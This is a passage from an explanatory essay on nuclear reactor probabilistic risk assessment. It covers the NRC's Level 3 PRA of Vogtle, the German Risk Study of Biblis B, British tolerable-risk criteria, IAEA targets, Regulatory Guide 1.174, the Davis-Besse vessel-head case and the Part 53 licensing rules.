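The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announced the draft summary that completes the project, and the NRC accepted comments on the draft until 20 July 2026.

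Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, brought the main results together. These describe the plant as it was in 2012:

| Source of the release | Releases (per million years) | Yearly risk of fatal cancer for a person within 10 miles (per billion) | Average economic loss within 50 miles (2015 dollars per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, internal events and floods | 69 | 25 | 80,000 |
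| One reactor at power, all hazards | 160 | 64 | 230,000 |
| One reactor at low power or shut down, internal events only | 47 | 14 | 150,000 |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 0.58 | 0.63 | 8,400 |
| Both reactors and the pools together, one size of earthquake | 0.031 | 0.056 | 590 |

The cancer risk from a reactor at power is about a thirtieth of the limit in the safety goals, and the NRC had already described the margin as substantial in 2023. The plant runs about 93 per cent of the time, yet the third row shows that internal events in the few weeks a year when a reactor is not at full power produce more than half as much cancer risk as they do in the rest of the year, and about twice the economic loss. Shutdown was one of the omissions the Kouts committee pointed out in 1990.

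Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, a companion paper, estimated how often both reactors would be damaged at once. They went through the cutsets for one reactor and asked what would carry each failure over to the other. For an initiating event that always strikes both reactors, the frequency of double core damage from one cutset is

F × (C + P − CP),

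where F is the cutset's frequency at the first reactor, C is the chance that a shared cause also defeats the second, and P is the chance that the second fails independently. With F at 1 in a million per year, C at 0.2 and P at 0.01, the answer is about 2 in 10 million. There was little evidence for C, so they assigned 0.2 to most common-cause failures and 1 to some others, values they considered conservative.

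The total came to 13 per million years, about a tenth of the CDF of 125 per million for one reactor. If the two reactors had failed independently, the chance of losing both in the same year would have been some 800 times smaller. Earthquakes supply just over half of the total, and almost any shock above 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity would damage both cores. (The CDF is lower than the release frequency of 160 in the other paper, although a reactor can't have this kind of release without core damage. Neither paper reconciles the two.)

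Cooper and colleagues analysed a single earthquake scenario for an accident involving both reactors and their spent fuel pools. Water sloshes out of the pools and their liners tear, leaving about ten hours to start refilling the pools. Within the first day, the reactors need the same portable pumps, water tanks and staff. In the worst combination, a person living nearby has about a 1 in 500 chance of fatal cancer. That is around twenty times the typical SOARCA figure, although the sites differ and the evacuation in this scenario goes badly. The pools give the population more than twice the radiation dose that the two reactors do. The scenario is so rare that it adds almost nothing to the average risk.

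The team never calculated the total risk for the site. It lacked some of the inputs, such as estimates for accidents involving one reactor and both pools, and it thought a total would offer no new insight, though people living nearby might still want to know it.

Fewer outsiders seem to have checked this work than checked NUREG-1150. The NRC's safety advisers, an owners' group and an internal panel reviewed it. The NRC's *L3PRA Project Volume 5 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2026) lists only two public comments on the shutdown volume, one of them from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby. Writing for the institute, Anderson (2026) said in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report “Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)”* that the project confirmed SOARCA, showed very large margins, and gave no grounds for requiring Level 3, multi-unit or shutdown PRAs at existing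 plants. The margins are real at Vogtle, but the shutdown result is a reason to want at least that part of the analysis at other plants, since an owner who models only full power would miss a large share of the risk.

### Why the estimates changed

| Study | Question | Method | Main result | Why it differs from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | How great is the risk from 100 reactors? | Full PRA of two plants | Core melt about 50 per million reactor-years; few early deaths | First full calculation |
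| CRAC-II, 1982 | How far should reactors be from cities? | Assumed releases at 91 sites | Up to about 100,000 early deaths | Worst cases, with no plant-by-plant frequencies |
| NUREG-1150, 1990 | What are the risks at five plants, and how uncertain are they? | Full PRAs with expert panels | Mean CDFs of 4 to 340 per million, internal events | Plants, data and physics |
| SOARCA, 2012 onwards | What would selected accidents do? | Detailed simulation at three plants | Slower, smaller releases; almost no early deaths | Physics and evacuation models; narrower scope |
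| Level 3 PRA, 2022–2026 | What are the risks from a whole site? | PRA of two reactors and their spent fuel | CDF of 125 per million for one reactor at power | Much wider scope; a different plant |

Some estimates changed because the plants were improved. Zion's owner cut the plant's risk estimate to less than a fifth of its earlier value by addressing one weakness. At Vogtle, new pump seals and FLEX, the industry's programme of backup portable equipment, reduce the estimated release frequency from 160 to 100 per million years. Anderson credits FLEX with roughly halving core damage frequency.

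New data have both raised and lowered the estimates. The NRC observed in 1990 that operating experience had revealed failures that the 1975 team had not fully recognised, but also new ways to recover a plant during an accident. A better understanding of accident physics accounts for most of the fall in predicted early deaths, since a containment that holds for a day gives people time to leave.

Changes in scope are the easiest revisions to mistake for changes in safety. Surry's 1990 figure of 40 per million covers only internal events, while Vogtle's 2026 figure of 125 also includes fires, earthquakes and high winds, so comparing them does not show that reactors became three times as dangerous. At Vogtle, including those hazards more than doubles the calculated release frequency, though the reactor itself is unchanged.

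## Reactor risk assessment in Germany, Britain and the IAEA standards

The Biblis B reactor in West Germany allows a cleaner comparison than Surry and Vogtle because one organisation assessed the same plant twice, ten years apart. The first assessment followed the American method closely. In the second, the analysts no longer calculated how many people an accident would harm and mainly looked for changes to make to the plant.

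### The first study of Biblis B

West Germany's research ministry commissioned the German Risk Study. Adolf Birkhofer, a Munich professor who also chaired the country's Reactor Safety Commission, led the study. In *The German Risk Study for Nuclear Power Plants*, he explained that it did not simply borrow the American results because German plants differed in design from the American plants Surry and Peach Bottom and had about three times as many people living nearby.

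The Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a reactor safety research company, did most of the plant analysis. Its results, known as Phase A, appeared in August 1979. The team examined about 70 accident sequences and put the frequency of core melt at 9 in 100,000 per year. Nearly two-thirds of this came from small leaks in the reactor's cooling pipes. Such a leak would occur 2.7 times in 1,000 years, and the safety systems would fail to cope with it about 2 per cent of the time:

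0.0027 × 0.021 = 0.000057 per year

The second factor was high because operators had to manually start and control the system that cooled the reactor through its steam generators. Large pipe breaks contributed less than 1 per cent.

Another sequence had played a dominant role in the interim results of November 1977. In this sequence, a relief valve on the pressuriser opens during a disturbance and then fails to close, causing a small leak. The plant's engineers made changes that greatly reduced the sequence's probability. Sixteen months after the interim results, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island. The German analysts had identified this equipment failure, though they had not predicted what the American operators would do after it.

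Phase A also estimated harm to the public from 25 German plants, all assumed to be identical to Biblis B. In about 95 per cent of core melts, the containment would hold for roughly a day before pressure burst it. More than 99 per cent of melts would cause no early deaths. Many people could die later from cancer, and on average about half of those deaths might occur outside West Germany. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute critical of nuclear power, wrote a parallel study challenging the official one.

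### The second study

Work on Phase B began in 1981. According to GRS's *German Risk Study Nuclear Power Plants Phase B* (1990), the English summary of a report from June 1989, the safety systems at Biblis B would fail to control an accident about 3 times in 100,000 years. That was a third of the Phase A figure. The causes had also changed, as the results for accidents starting inside the plant show:

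| How the accident starts | Phase A (per million years) | Phase B (per million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak in a cooling pipe | 57 | 3.7 |
| Loss of grid power | 13 | 2.2 |
| Relief valve sticks open during a disturbance | 9 | 0.8 |
| Loss of main feedwater and main heat sink together | under 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Events that Phase A did not analyse | – | 8.7 |
| Everything else | 7 | 3.7 |
| Total | 86 | 26 |

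The owner had partly automated the cooldown after a small leak, which removed much of the burden on the operators, and had provided a way to restore grid power to the safety equipment if the emergency diesels failed. For the accidents that Phase A had included, the total fell by a factor of about five. Hoertner and von Linden, in *German Risk Study*, attribute part of this drop to better failure data and more realistic assumptions about how much equipment a reactor needs to survive. Phase A had counted the core as melted whenever the safety systems fell short of the licensing requirements. GRS also counted some changes that the owner had planned but not yet made.

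The fourth row is the most awkward for the Phase A study, because the first stage of this accident had already happened at Biblis B. In its early years, the plant had sometimes lost both its main supply of water to the steam generators and the condenser that normally removes the heat. The Phase A analysts treated these events as the early problems of a new plant and assumed that they would happen much less often in future. Records from 1980 onwards showed them happening 0.29 times a year, or about once every three and a half years. In Phase B they became the largest single contributor.

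GRS then asked what operators could do after the safety systems had failed. Most of the remaining accidents developed slowly, which left time to improvise, and the reactor was still at high pressure. Operators could open valves to lower the pressure in the steam generators, then refill them from the feedwater tank or with fire pumps. If that failed, they could open the pressuriser valves so that the emergency pumps could push water into the reactor. Engineers call both methods "bleed and feed". To make them practical, the owner was to add connections for mobile pumps, a water-level probe inside the reactor vessel, and battery-powered controls for the pressuriser valves.

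These measures lowered GRS's estimate of core melt frequency to about 4.5 in a million per year, but there was little evidence for the reduction. The detailed procedures did not yet exist, so GRS assumed that bleed and feed would work 99 times out of 100, and less often in a few difficult cases. If the measures worked only half the time overall, core melts would be about three times as frequent as GRS estimated.

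Fewer core melts did not necessarily mean fewer of the worst releases. Phase A had estimated that steam explosions would make the containment fail early about twice in a million years. GRS now considered such explosions extremely improbable, but it had found that hydrogen could build up and burn violently enough to threaten the containment. If hydrogen burns broke the containment in every low-pressure core melt, early failures would happen 4 times in a million years. Engineers were still developing igniters and catalysts to prevent such failures. GRS concluded that nobody could yet quantify the risk from a core melt, and it did not repeat the calculation of deaths.

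### Farmer's line

At an IAEA symposium in 1967, before the American study began, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed using probabilities to judge reactors. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe his proposal in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. Farmer wanted a reactor to cause less than 0.01 premature deaths a year. To judge individual accidents, he drew a line on a graph of frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and any accident above the line was too frequent for its size.

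The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales. An accident that released ten times as much iodine as another therefore had to be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power 1.5), so the line allowed large accidents to contribute less to the total risk than small ones. Later British versions used a slope of −1, which allowed each tenfold range of releases to contribute equally. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor on the line would pose to any one person and suggested it would be negligible.

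Farmer's proposal gave designers a target for every size of accident, whereas the design-basis approach had divided accidents into credible and incredible. But the line was the same near a city as on an empty coast, where a release of iodine would do far less harm. It also applied to one accident at a time, so an analyst could divide an accident into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, and move all of them below the line without making the reactor any safer. Limits on the total across all accidents avoid this problem. In 1979 G. H. Kinchin, also of the Atomic Energy Authority, proposed limits on deaths rather than releases, with separate curves for early and delayed deaths. He thought the early deaths from 100 British reactors should be roughly comparable with those from meteorites, a comparison the American study had used to reassure the public. He would have allowed 30 times as much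 risk of delayed death.

### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

In the 1980s, the Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build Britain's first large pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. A public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield examined the plan. The government's nuclear inspectors had published their assessment principles in 1979. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Layfield noted that these principles differed from the board's design criteria. He wanted the inspectors and the board to remove any avoidable inconsistencies.

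Layfield's more influential recommendation, in 1986, was that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, should publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public ought to tolerate. He said that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. Many experts thought the subject too difficult for the public. HSE disagreed, and responded to Layfield by publishing *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) for general readers. Twenty-four organisations and individuals had commented on it by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. HSE revised it in 1992, after an inquiry into another reactor, at Hinkley Point.

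HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control and goes on trying to reduce it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. The 1992 edition has four levels:

| Yearly risk of death | What it is for | HSE's comparison or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
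| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Proposed as a limit by Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Being electrocuted at home |

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. It can refuse to pay for an improvement only if the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and it must spend proportionately more where the risk is higher. If a hypothetical improvement cost £3 million and had a safety benefit worth £1 million, an operator close to the upper limit might have to make it, while one close to the broadly acceptable level could probably decline.

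These levels protect individuals, but an accident can do enormous damage without giving any one person a high risk of death. HSE's inspectors therefore had separate targets for accidents. A large release was to happen no more than once in 10 million reactor-years, as far as was reasonably practicable. A smaller release that would still give the most exposed person a very high dose of radiation was to happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. No single accident sequence leading to the smaller release was to have a frequency above 1 in 10 million per year. The total for all such sequences was also limited, so designers could not meet the target by dividing accidents into variants.

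HSE described how an inspector would use these figures. Suppose that the main pumps feeding the boilers fail once in 100 years, and that the reactor then fails to shut down once in 100,000 times. Both failures together would occur with a frequency of 1 in 10 million per year, and the inspector moves on to the case where the reactor does shut down. If the emergency pumps might not cool it reliably enough, the inspector asks for a second set. If a single electrical fault could stop both sets, the inspector asks for one to run on steam. The inspector uses the figures mainly to decide where to add protection.

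HSE also limited the reliability an operator could claim. For computer software in a safety system, it considered one failure in 10,000 demands the best that anyone could justify, so a reactor with computerised shutdown also needed a simpler hard-wired system. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a stricter Canadian proposal of 1978, under which nobody could claim that a special safety system would be unavailable less than one time in 1,000, whatever the analysis showed. Such caps force designers to provide several independent layers of protection, because they cannot show a very low overall risk by claiming that one layer is nearly perfect.

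In 1988 HSE put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million per year, but said the true figure might be up to ten times higher because of human behaviour and other factors the analysis could not quantify. This was more candid than the margins in the Reactor Safety Study's summary. The benchmark for new stations and the broadly acceptable level also differ by a factor of ten, so the calculation alone cannot reliably show where between them a station lies.

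### The IAEA's targets and guides

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, set numerical targets in 1988. Severe core damage should happen less than about once in 10,000 years at an existing plant, and no more than about once in 100,000 years at a new one. Accident management and containment should make large releases that need a rapid response outside the plant at least ten times rarer than severe core damage. INSAG later added that designers of new plants should practically eliminate accidents leading to large early releases. By the Phase B estimates, Biblis B would meet the core-damage target for new plants with bleed and feed, but would exceed it by a factor of three without it.

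The targets are not law, and the IAEA's safety standards generally bind a country only if it adopts them. The standards have two tiers: requirements, and guides that recommend ways of meeting them. The general requirements for safety assessment, GSR Part 4, call for both probabilistic analysis and the older deterministic kind, based on design-basis accidents. The IAEA's current guides for reactor PSAs are *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) and *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025).

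There is no such guide for Level 3, the stage that covers harm to the public. The only IAEA publication on it dates from 1996, according to IAEA (2025), a plan for a new guide. France was sceptical, pointing out in comments collected in IAEA's *DS560 Draft DPP for the Safety Guide on Development and Application* (2025) that no IAEA standard requires a Level 3 PSA, that national rules are not harmonised, and that few countries do such studies routinely. Phase A and the American study of 1975 had both treated harm to the public as the main result, but international practice has settled on the two earlier stages, which are more useful for deciding what to fix in a plant but less informative about the risk to people living nearby.

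National regulators have fitted the method into their own systems. Russia's regulator, Rostechnadzor, drew on the IAEA's recommendations for its own Level 1 guide, which covers internal events at full power and in every other operating state. *Recent PSA developments and use of PSA applications in Belgium* (Claus, Delvax and colleagues, 2024) describes PSA as a complement to deterministic analysis. Britain still has numerical targets for accidents. ONR says that they are not legal limits and that operators need not use them, but that its own assessors should check a plant against them or an equivalent. Designers have a good reason to adopt them anyway. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for the UK EPR reactor, uses design objectives set at the broadly acceptable level to help show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

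### Who has to prove what

West German owners had to show that their plants could withstand the design-basis accidents. The risk study was additional to this requirement, and the research ministry paid for it. Biblis B did not have to meet any particular core melt frequency, so the analysts had to persuade the owner that any weakness they found was worth repairing. They often succeeded, perhaps partly because the owner had little to lose from a high estimate.

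Under the IAEA standards, whoever is responsible for a plant must also assess it, but each country's regulator decides what counts as adequate. An operator could therefore follow the same Level 1 guide in two countries, get the same result, and face different consequences.

In Britain the burden of proof falls mainly on the operator, which has to produce a safety case that satisfies the regulator. The operator must show that the risk is below the upper limit and explain why it has not reduced the risk further. To reject an improvement the regulator wants, it has to show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the regulator does not have to prove that the plant is unsafe without the change. The estimate of the benefit usually comes from the operator's own PSA, so the regulator needs enough expertise to challenge the model.

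## How American regulators came to use the numbers

In January 1979 the NRC's commissioners told their staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study. By 1998 the agency had numerical goals for reactor risk and a guide to how much risk an owner could add by changing a plant. To write the goals and the guide, it had to decide whether to trust a PRA's estimate of total risk, or only its rankings of failures and its estimates of how much a change would raise or lower the risk.

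### Totals, rankings and differences

People who distrust totals argue that many errors affect both sides of a comparison and partly cancel. The invented plant with two diesel generators is estimated to lose grid power 0.05 times a year and to have a CDF of 7 in 100,000. If the grid really fails twice as often, the true CDF is 14 in 100,000, twice the estimate. An owner who relied on the original estimate would still choose the slightly better option, because halving the shared causes of diesel failure would lower the CDF to 9 in 100,000, while adding a third diesel would lower it to 10.

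Suppose instead that the grid figure is right, but the analyst left out earthquakes, which add 3 in 100,000 whatever the owner does about the diesels. The total is again too low, but the calculated benefit of halving the shared causes, 2.5 in 100,000, is correct.

Each kind of comparison is vulnerable to one of these errors. If the grid fails twice as often as assumed, the benefit doubles along with the total, so the estimated difference is as wrong as the total. If earthquakes are left out, each cause's share of the total is wrong. Shared causes make up about 70 per cent of the calculated CDF but only half of the true one.

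Comparing risk before and after a change does not cancel out a model's omissions if the change affects what was left out. If a plant's owner removed the braces that hold the emergency diesel generators in place during an earthquake, a model without earthquakes would show no increase in risk.

The argument for using totals is that a comparison cannot show whether a plant is safe enough. The best available repair to a dangerous plant may leave it dangerous. Regulators also need absolute figures to weigh costs. In the 1990s the NRC valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a population. At that rate, a $1 million improvement was worth making if the PRA estimated that it would avoid 1,000 person-rem. But if the PRA overstated accident frequencies tenfold, the improvement would avoid only 100 person-rem and would not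 be worth the money.

### The safety goals of 1986

The NRC adopted absolute safety goals in August 1986, after publishing a first version in 1983. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the commissioners warned in 1983 against judging plants by comparing existing PRAs with the goals, because analysts had not done the PRAs consistently and the uncertainties were large.

The goals set two numerical limits. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the area, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying from cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000, the limits are 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per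 year.

Checking a plant against these limits takes a Level 3 PRA, which few owners have. The NRC therefore uses a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year as a working substitute for the cancer goal, and a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per year for the goal on prompt deaths. A plant whose CDF is exactly at the limit meets the cancer goal as long as an accident gives each neighbour less than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer:

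0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 per year

The chance was about 1 in 10,000 for the accidents in the SOARCA study. If that is typical, the substitute is about 200 times stricter than the goal, which leaves room for a large error in the total.

The goals were policy rather than regulation. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use them when deciding on requirements for the whole industry, but not when licensing particular plants. This made sense because random errors in separate PRAs tend to average out over many plants, although errors that all analysts share, such as leaving out the same kind of accident, do not.

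### The 1995 policy and Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC already used probabilities in a few narrow areas, such as the hazard to a site from aircraft or tornadoes. In August 1995 it adopted a general policy on PRA (Federal Register, 1995). The commissioners wanted to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the older rules based on design-basis accidents and to support defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. The commissioners also wanted the analyses to be realistic and the supporting data to be public.

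The staff could use PRA to remove needlessly strict requirements or to justify new ones. Twelve of the 17 organisations and individuals who commented on the draft explicitly supported wider use. One suspected a bias towards deregulation, and another feared an extra layer of rules. The commissioners told those worried about uncertainty that it comes from limited knowledge and exists under any approach, and that PRA often exposes it. As an example of a probability judgement hidden in the old rules, they noted that the list of design-basis accidents left out a rupture of the reactor vessel as too improbable.

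The commissioners did not think the Individual Plant Examinations were good enough to serve as a complete basis for such decisions. The staff still had to say what an owner would need to show, and in 1998 they issued Regulatory Guide 1.174. It applies when an owner asks to change its licensing basis, the set of requirements under which the plant operates. The current edition, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), has five principles. The change should comply with the regulations (or come with a request for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and add little or no risk, and the owner should monitor its effects. The numbers mainly concern the fourth principle:

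| Calculated increase in CDF (per year) | Calculated increase in LERF (per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and the total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
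| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner of the invented plant asks to test its diesels less often, and that this raises each diesel's chance of failing on its own from 0.045 to 0.05. The chance that both are out rises from 0.007025 to 0.0075, and the CDF rises by

0.05 × 0.000475 × 0.2 = 0.00000475 per year,

or about 5 in a million. The LERF, a tenth of the CDF at this plant, rises by about 5 in 10 million. Both increases are in the middle row. The new total CDF is 7.5 in 100,000, which is under the limit, and so is the total LERF, so the NRC would consider the request.

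But if the omitted earthquakes add 3 in 100,000, the total exceeds 1 in 10,000 and the request fails. The estimated increase is also sensitive to small errors. Less frequent testing might leave shared faults unnoticed for longer, as happened with the relays at the Kahl reactor. If the probability of a shared failure rose from 0.005 to 0.0055, the increase in CDF would be almost 1 in 100,000, the upper limit of the middle row.

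The NRC therefore treats the boundaries as approximate and examines a request more closely when the results fall near one. Its staff expect fewer modelling problems when they need only the change in risk, because a proposed change usually affects only part of the model. They are warier of rankings that combine different hazards, because analysts often treat fires or earthquakes more pessimistically than pipe breaks, which can make pipe breaks look less important than they are.

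If a change affects something the PRA leaves out, the owner has to extend the model or assess the effect by other means. This works only if the owner knows about the omission. The guide also acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC used the guide for a decision it was not designed for. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is a pressurised water reactor whose vessel has a removable steel head six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head to the control rods. Inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around some nozzles. Such cracks could let the pressure inside the vessel blow a nozzle out and leave a hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

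Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs what followed. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff borrowed the five principles from the guide. In September 2001 they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and they drafted a shutdown order. In late November the NRC agreed to FirstEnergy's offer to shut the plant down by 16 February and take some precautions until then.

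To estimate the risk of waiting, the NRC assumed that a cracked nozzle would cause a medium-sized leak about once in 50 years. FirstEnergy put the chance that such a leak would damage the core at 1 in 370. The added CDF was

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year.

The NRC estimated the added probability of core damage over the seven weeks from the end of December at about 5 in a million. (Seven weeks' share of the annual figure is closer to 7 in a million.) NRC officials later denied having used the 5-in-a-million figure, but it appears in the assessment they sent to FirstEnergy a year after the decision.

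The result was a reason to refuse under the guide's standards. An increase of 5.4 in 100,000 per year would have roughly doubled the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), and it was more than five times the level above which the NRC does not normally consider a change. Officials replied that the increase was temporary. But separate NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a ceiling of 5 in 10 million for the added probability of core damage, a tenth of the estimated value.

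Staff members gave the estimate very different weight. One wanted the plant shut because the data on cracks were too poor for any probabilistic decision. Others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, and another ignored it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven much of the decision. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter.

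In March 2002, after the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16 square inches. The lining was not designed for this, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

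The estimate had not included corrosion. NRC staff thought that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless deposits, and they had considered only whether a nozzle might blow out. Yet French engineers had found boric acid corrosion during the 1990s, and NRC staff had accepted in an internal 1994 memo that a leak could corrode the head. They set the problem aside because some analyses indicated that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

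GAO's consultants, who included Thomas Pigford from the Three Mile Island commission, said that a proper uncertainty analysis would probably have shown the estimate to be of little value. Subtracting one risk estimate from another did not fix the problem, because the danger of waiting came mainly from the corrosion, which the model omitted. Even so, the flawed estimate was high enough to justify refusing the delay under the NRC's own thresholds, which the agency did not follow.

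### Accident precursors

Through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the NRC works out how close plants have come to an accident. Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up the programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. Its analysts study events and faults at operating reactors that could have been the first steps towards core damage. If an initiating event has occurred, they calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If a plant has only been running with a fault, they calculate the increase in the probability of core damage over that period due to the fault.

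An event with a result of 1 in 1,000 or more is a significant precursor. In a 2004 paper, the NRC listed the programme's purposes, which include tracking trends in risk and partly checking the accident scenarios that PRAs predict. The check is partial because the analysts use PRA models to estimate what might have happened next.

For Davis-Besse, the result in the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) was about 6 in 1,000, some 1,200 times the estimate from 2001. The two calculations cover different periods and different faults:

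| | Estimate for the 2001 decision | Precursor analysis, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Seven weeks of delay | The year before the shutdown |
| Faults | Cracked nozzles | Cracked nozzles, the corroded head, the emergency sump and the high-pressure pumps |
| Medium-sized break | 0.02 per year | 0.015 per year |
| Large break | Not included | 0.03 per year |
| Added probability of core damage | 5 in a million | 6 in 1,000 |

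The sump collects water that spills from the reactor so that pumps can send it back to the core. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that loose paint and other debris could have blocked it, and that debris could have ruined the high-pressure pumps. The most likely path to core damage was a large break in the corroded head (0.03), a blocked sump (0.2) and operators unable to recover from the blockage (0.8):

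0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

This path alone accounts for most of the total. The 2001 figure for medium-sized breaks was slightly higher than the later one, but the 2001 estimate omitted the large break, which corrosion had made about 6,000 times more likely than usual. It was also made without any knowledge of the sump and pumps.

With the sump and pumps working normally, the corroded head alone would have added more than 1 in 10,000 to the risk over the year. Seven weeks' share of that is more than 1.3 in 100,000, at least two and a half times the 2001 figure. Most of the 1,200-fold gap therefore comes from the longer period and the other faults, which nobody had considered when regulators allowed the delay.

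The precursor figure is very uncertain. The analysts could not produce a probability distribution for it, so they varied their assumptions and got results from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Their value of 0.2 for the blocked sump is a geometric mean, an average of the kind the Lewis Committee had criticised. It did little harm here because the estimates ranged only from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the bounds for the control rods had been a million times apart.

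If 100 reactors each had a CDF of 5 in 100,000 a year, close to Davis-Besse's baseline, together they would average 0.005 core-damage accidents a year. The hidden faults at Davis-Besse alone added slightly more than that. This shows how much risk can come from a plant that differs from its model, though one case does not prove that the industry's totals are too low.

### Part 53 and the rewriting of the rules

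Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to already licensed plants with light-water reactors, the type that nearly all American plants use. Developers of other kinds of reactor had to fit their designs into Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes those parts as prescriptive and built around light-water reactors. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write an alternative that would work for any reactor technology.

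The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional, and developers can still use the older routes, Parts 50 and 52. PRA has a more central role in Part 53. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, says that Part 53 uses PRA safety standards to evaluate licence requirements, unlike the older routes. The NRC says that developers will have more flexibility in design and operation, based on their risk analyses.

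A new design has no existing licence to serve as a baseline, so a reviewer can't judge it only by the small difference in risk that a change would make. The PRA's estimate of total risk matters more, and it is based on less operating experience. Engineers can still use the rankings to find weak points, but the case for relying on comparisons is weaker than it was for the older plants.

The NRC finished Part 53 during a much larger revision. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to speed up licensing and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. So far the order has affected PRA mainly through the rules the NRC is writing to carry it out. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July on a 553-page proposal covering licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites. In September, according to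 Newsroom America, the NRC said its proposed overhaul would cut outdated requirements and add "risk-informed flexibility" for existing plants and new applicants. That description covers only looser rules, although in 1995 the commissioners had allowed PRA to support stricter ones too.

The NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants can now support a commercial licence with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. They must identify any differences from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The announcement gives PRA no new role, but the demonstration data could fill some of the gaps in a new design's PRA.

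The following month the NRC announced a rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who had commented on the draft PRA policy in 1994. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee should still review first-of-a-kind designs, whose PRAs have the least experience behind them. But a familiar plant may have a problem that nobody recognises as significant. In 2001, for example, the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and did not expect corrosion of the vessel head at Davis-Besse.

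## Keeping the assessment current while a plant runs

Davis-Besse differed from its model because of faults that nobody knew about. Plants also come to differ from their models through ordinary, well-documented changes, as owners replace pumps, rewrite procedures and take equipment apart for repair. Owners who wanted to keep using their PRAs had to keep updating them, and some also recalculated the risk whenever they took equipment out of service.

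### Living PRA

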